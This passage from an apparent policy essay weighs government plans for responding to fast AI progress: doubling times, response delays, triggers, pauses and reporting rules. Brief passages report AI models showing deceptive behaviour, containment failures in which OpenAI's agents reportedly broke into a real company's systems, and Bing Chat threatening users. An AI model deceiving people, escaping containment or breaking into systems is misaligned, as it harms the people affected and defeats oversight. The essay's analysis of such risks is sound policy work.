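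If AI speeds up AI research, the next models may speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and speaks for herself. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that "we are running out of time", but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that governments or the companies could stop the work.

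An invented example shows why compounding would be so damaging to a plan. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take just under 10 months instead of 12, and six take about 15 months instead of 24. The total can never exceed 20 months, however many doublings there are:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

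A two-year process that began today would therefore finish too late even if AI became dangerous only at a horizon of a million hours. No real technology could follow this curve forever, because some resource would eventually run short. But any plan that relies on ordinary lawmaking would fail if the curve held for even a year or so.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress can also change faster than plans do. Zvi recounts that only six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's published estimate of its own acceleration was at least 1.5 times. A plan that officials review once a year could rely on a badly outdated doubling time for most of that year.

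### Signs that progress is slower

METR also gave reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index it used measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

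The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration is less likely to reinforce itself. Outsiders will struggle to settle the question while so much of METR's evidence remains secret.

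Naam himself argues that AI does much worse at real work than at benchmarks, based on data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research. At an 80% success rate, AI models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If real-world ability grew as fast as the benchmark, it would reach the benchmark's current level in about 20 months. That would give governments some time but wouldn't remove the problem. But Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, so the gap is widening.

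OpenAI's data look less reassuring at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* estimates that in March OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Unless the mix of tasks had changed, this suggests that the length of task agents could complete at that level of reliability doubled in less than seven months. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to only 25% for those that involved writing code for running models.

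METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America, progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI tests, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful.

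Because of this difference, a government should expect to have less time to respond to some dangers than to others. Hacking resembles the tasks on which progress is fastest, because an attack either works or fails and the model can try again. Choosing a promising research direction requires more judgment, so full automation of AI research may take longer than the benchmarks suggest. A government should therefore estimate a separate doubling time for each danger.

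### Which delays can a government shorten?

Defenders of planning answer the objection about time by saying that a government can pass conditional powers in advance, prepare drafts and staff, set triggers early, or slow AI development down. The table below combines the first two and adds better reporting and detection.

The slow case uses the delays from the Medicare breach, then adds one year for a law and two years for a rule. The prepared government already has the law, a drafted order and a 72-hour reporting rule. Its decision takes one month and its order takes two, as in the novice test. The last column assumes that the developer also detects problems within a week. Danger again begins at a horizon of 40 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months.

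| | Unprepared | Prepared | Prepared, with fast detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 days | 54 days | 7 days |
| Reporting | 29 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Decision | 365 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Effect | 730 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total | 1,178 days | 147 days | 100 days |
| Growth in the horizon | About 800 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Highest workable trigger | 3 minutes | 17 hours | 23 hours |

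The unprepared government would have needed to start before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, since that model already had a time horizon of about four minutes.

*Conditional powers* remove the year of lawmaking from the delay, because legislators pass the law before the trigger is met. Congress can also use the law to shorten the rulemaking, the longest part of the delay, by setting an agency a strict deadline or telling it to skip the usual public comment. But legislators have to do this without an emergency to hurry them, so the law is more likely to take as long as the CHIPS Act than the CARES Act. If the danger is less than a year away, the powers will come too late unless legislators have already begun.

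*Drafts and trained staff* mainly shorten the time an order takes to come into effect. Cutting that time from six months to two would raise the highest workable trigger from 14 hours to 28, ignoring other delays. Much of this work can start immediately, without waiting for a new law, because an agency can usually draft an order and hire inspectors with its existing powers and budget, although it can issue the order only if a law allows it.

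Neither reply helps a government learn of the danger. Detection takes up more than a third of the total in the middle column. To shorten it, developers would have to monitor their models continuously, as OpenAI now tries to do, or outside evaluators would have to be working inside the companies already, so that they don't need to negotiate access first. Australia's experience suggests that giving every developer a contact who answers at any hour would also help, and would be cheaper.

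*Early triggers* start the response sooner but do not shorten any delay. Because they act on weaker evidence, they produce more false alarms. They also work only if the trigger has not yet been reached. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a government that planned to begin preparing at that point should begin now. Choosing an earlier trigger would not gain it any time, because that point has also passed.

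*Slowing development* lengthens the doubling time but doesn't change any of the delays. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 2.8 times in a year instead of 8, and a government with a one-year delay could wait until the horizon reached 14 hours instead of 5. Slowing growth this much has the same effect as halving all four delays, so it is the most powerful of the replies if it works.

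Slowing development is also the hardest response to carry out. A short pause gains very little. Even if every developer had joined OpenAI's two-week pause in training and progress had stopped completely, the pause would have prevented only about 8% of growth in the horizon. A longer slowdown would have to cover all the leading developers, including those abroad, or the rest would continue at the old pace. A government would also need the legal power to impose it, and that power takes as long to obtain as any other. Officials who expect to slow development in an emergency should therefore ask for that power first, while the horizon is still well below the level they fear.

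## Do such plans become a reason to delay?

Some people think the danger already justifies stopping, and would tell those officials not to wait for an emergency. If they are right, a government that spends a year choosing triggers wastes that year. Leong accepts in *AI Risk Agility Plans v0.1* that people who already want a pause may see such a plan as a distraction or even "an excuse to delay".

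A plan is a distraction if it uses up staff, money and political attention that could have gone towards a halt, and an excuse if it makes inaction easier to defend. A minister with no AI policy has to explain why the government is doing nothing, but one with a published plan can say that no model has reached the trigger. Developers can say the same, and if the trigger is hard to reach, they can keep saying it until it is too late to respond.

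Waiting could also make a halt harder to achieve. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that a developer on the verge of human-level AI would lose enormous profits by pausing, while a competitor might cause the disaster anyway. It argues that probably no one could judge the risk rationally under that pressure. By then, AI might also have changed the economy so much that an old plan no longer fits. But the essay also notes that the public already dislikes AI and may turn further against it if it takes people's jobs, which could make a later pause easier to achieve.

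### Conditions that people might have named in 2020

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short internet post, suggests that AI companies should behave as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago. It imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause development if an AI system:

- showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims;
- broke out of containment in a toy example;
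- showed some ability to act as an agent.

The post argues that AI models have now done all of these things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. By the post's standard, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if no model has clearly met the conditions, as critics may argue.

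Nobody agreed to these conditions in 2020. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky dates his work on such company policies to 2023, and in September 2024 he still called if-then commitments an "emerging framework". By December 2024, only three companies had published relatively detailed versions, while sixteen had announced that they intended to write something similar (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The commitment in the post is hypothetical, so no company broke a promise by ignoring it.

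Hindsight also influenced the choice of conditions. The post lists things that models had already done, whereas someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. Two of the conditions are too loose to be useful triggers. Game-playing programs arguably had some ability to act as agents before 2020, and a program that bluffs at poker could count as deceptive, so a company that had adopted this wording might have had to pause the same day.

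The containment condition is harder to dismiss. LawAI (2026) reports that in the weeks before 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, which goes well beyond a toy example. A cautious person in 2020 would very likely have thought this called for a response. OpenAI and Anthropic did respond, but with partial pauses that lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

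The post is most convincing as a warning that standards can slip. People get used to each new ability, so the next one seems like a small step. A government can guard against this by publishing its conditions now, with a date, and requiring officials to explain any later decision to weaken them. People in 2030 would then have a record of what would have alarmed people in 2026. For example, OpenAI wrote down its Critical threshold for hacking in 2025 and declared in 2026 that a model had met it. Meeting a threshold set beforehand is much firmer evidence than meeting one made up afterwards.

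### Who has to produce the evidence?

A trigger requires evidence before action, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries stalled regulation by demanding evidence. Casper and colleagues find the same "deny and delay playbook" in debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. To show how familiar the language is, they ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. These come from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

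Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 proposal that resembles a risk-agility plan. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by seventeen researchers, asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. One of its four milestones was a blueprint of possible policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but so vague that nobody could tell when a government had reached them. They worry that others could use similar arguments to stall. They add that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties do not make the argument wrong, but a policymaker would want to know about them.

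Waiting for evidence is less reasonable because AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. Even an accurate record can mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

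Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should restrict AI immediately. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing knowledge.

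The paper lists 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report their computing power and any serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. By February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15, according to the paper. The United Kingdom and the United States had each enacted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI. California and New York have since passed reporting laws.

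This argument is a strong objection to a plan whose triggers depend on evidence that nobody has to produce. If testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid setting off a trigger by not testing. But the argument supports a plan that begins with compulsory reporting and testing, and it is compatible with postponing harsher restrictions.

### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes the fullest case for preparing now and restricting later. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate well. A preview of the essay, on Winter and Bullock's website, lists five assumptions:

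1. "Transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, might arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments take sensible measures.
3. It is very uncertain how and when it will develop and how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some government oversight because it will have military as well as civilian uses.
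5. Governments need so long to build the necessary institutions that they cannot afford to wait until the uncertainty is gone.

The published essay leaves out the second assumption. That makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept, because someone who expects AI to end in disaster can still agree with the other four. Some optimism remains, though, because Winter and Bullock still rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

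They think people who would leave AI to the market usually assume, perhaps without realising it, that AI will never become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might matter as much to armies. Companies could write good safety standards together but could not force a competitor to follow them. An unprepared government might also panic and impose bad rules, which would harm the companies too.

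They object that strict precaution would forbid every revolutionary technology, since all of them carry risks. They answer the argument from extinction by saying that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so a ban could itself lead to a catastrophe. The stakes may therefore be huge on both sides, but they need not be equal. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one can still favour a ban.

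Most of the measures they recommend concern information and staff:

- *Reporting.* Developers would send safety information to a federal agency. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Independent audits would follow later and cost somewhat more.
- *Whistleblowers.* California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A federal law would protect anyone who reports a serious danger to the right agency.
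- *Definitions.* Regulators would decide which models the rules cover, because they can update a definition faster than legislators can. A Californian bill of 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.
- *Testing and security.* Congress would give the federal testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money, and the government would write voluntary security standards for developers.
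- *Hiring.* Agencies would recruit more experts than they currently need and could call on a reserve of specialists in an emergency.
- *State laws.* Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost unlimited money on this, even if a particular measure had a 95% chance of being wasted. They think the burden on companies would be negligible because taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

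Winter and Bullock do not settle when a government should move from preparing for dangerous AI to restricting it. They accept that a substantive response could become necessary if dangerous AI were imminent, but they give no trigger or date. One reader of a shorter version that Bullock published in July called this the harder problem. Winter and Bullock left out wider emergency powers because they fear that governments would abuse them. A government that adopted only their list would know much more about AI but would still need a new law before it could stop a dangerous system. A risk-agility plan would have to add both a trigger for restrictions and the legal power to impose them.

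### People who want a halt now

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that waiting could eliminate some options, including a halt that countries can verify. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than people accept from any other technology. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the simplest reason for slowing down, which is that safety research takes time and developers may not have enough of it.

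Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The coalition would limit the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
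| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Gathering more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low enough that no developer could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and used about four times the permitted computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

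The agreement would also become less effective the longer governments waited. Better methods let developers get more ability from the same computing power, so a model trained just under the limit in a few years would be more dangerous than one trained today. AI chips could also spread to more places, making them harder to track. The halt therefore has its own decision point, which could come well before any model reaches a dangerous score. A government that watched only test scores might miss it, so its plan should include a signpost for whether a halt is still possible, such as the share of the world's AI chips whose location is known.

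But a halt can also be hard to undo. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty later made permanent, and bans on human cloning. Governments may never lift either. People may be glad of those bans, but the examples suggest that a temporary halt to AI could last much longer than its supporters intended.

Winter and Bullock say that someone who wants a halt should support a risk-agility plan in the meantime, because a treaty or a ban on new data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. An invented example shows what that choice depends on. Suppose that either a halt now or a well-timed response later would prevent disaster, and that a plan doubles the chance of the later response but halves the chance of the halt.

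| | Chance of a halt now | Chance of a timely response later, if there is no halt | Chance of one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt unlikely, no plan | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Halt unlikely, plan | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Halt plausible, no plan | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Halt plausible, plan | 15% | 20% | 32% |

The plan is well worth having if a halt is unlikely anyway, but it does harm if a halt is a real possibility. Even when a halt is unlikely, the plan does slight harm if the danger is too close for preparation to improve the later response. Scher and colleagues agree with Winter and Bullock that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, which favours the plan. However, both groups made that judgment before the incidents of summer 2026, and it could quickly become out of date.

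The two camps also want some of the same first steps. Scher and colleagues say that measures must be ready when world leaders decide to act, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. In a discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one commenter, accused of wanting a pause, replied with a list of immediate steps for governments: monitor computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international system of regulation. None of these steps is a pause, and a risk-agility plan could include them all.

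### People who fear that readiness invites overregulation

Libertarians worry instead that such plans will lead governments to act when they don't need to. Bullock (2026) concedes that, to them, his proposal may look like giving the government new powers and promising that it won't invent reasons to use them. An agency that has inspectors, a budget and a drafted order has an incentive to look for ways to use them.

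Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose provide information and staff, which are difficult to abuse. Casper and colleagues respond similarly to the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not avoid information to prevent this.

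Those replies work for whistleblower protection, but much less well for a power to block a release. A risk-agility plan needs that kind of power to be fast enough, so the features that reassure a pessimist alarm a libertarian. A trigger can help with both concerns if the law requires officials to act when a model reaches it and bars them from using the power before then. That would give them less discretion than a general power to restrict unsafe AI. Bullock adds that companies may prefer a prepared government if the public suddenly demands regulation, because its rules would be more competent and better targeted.

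### How to tell a plan from a postponement

Both camps could check whether a plan includes measures that start immediately, decisions with dates, and a default action if nobody decides. The right-hand column applies these checks to the invented novice test.

| Wording that postpones | Wording that commits the government |
|---|---|
| "We will monitor developments." | Developers must report test results and serious incidents from 1 March 2027. |
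| "We will legislate if necessary." | Ministers will introduce the bill for compulsory testing by 1 July 2027. |
| "Ministers will consider the findings." | If a model scores 40, compulsory testing begins after 30 days unless the minister signs a refusal and publishes the reasons. |
| "We will act when the evidence is clear." | If the institute has no reliable test by 1 January 2028, compulsory testing begins anyway. |

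The immediate measures should require the government to commit something, such as money or parliamentary time. A ministry that is stalling can easily promise to monitor, but it is less likely to hire 20 inspectors. Many of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend could go into this part of the plan, because they do not depend on any trigger.

A deadline makes delay visible. If a government promises a bill by 1 July, anyone can check on 2 July whether it exists, which they couldn't do if it had promised one "when necessary". The deadline should be based on the decision point, so that a government that meets it still has time to act. A minister may have good reasons to move a deadline, as the Environment Agency did for the Thames, but should publish the old date and the reasons.

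The default matters most when ministers would rather avoid the question. In the earlier version of the invented plan, nothing happened if the minister let the one-month deadline pass, whereas in the new version testing begins unless the minister stops it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a stronger default for developers. Whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would automatically pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place, and those who wanted to resume would have to justify it.

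An automatic response will sometimes follow a false alarm, so compulsory testing is a suitable default but a shutdown is not. The default also needs an end date, or it could become the indefinite halt that critics fear. For example, a restriction might lapse after 90 days unless the institute confirmed that the model was still above the trigger.

The last row of the table stops a missing or unreliable test from postponing the response forever. Someone who wants a halt now would still find these measures too weak, but would know by July 2027 whether the government was stalling.
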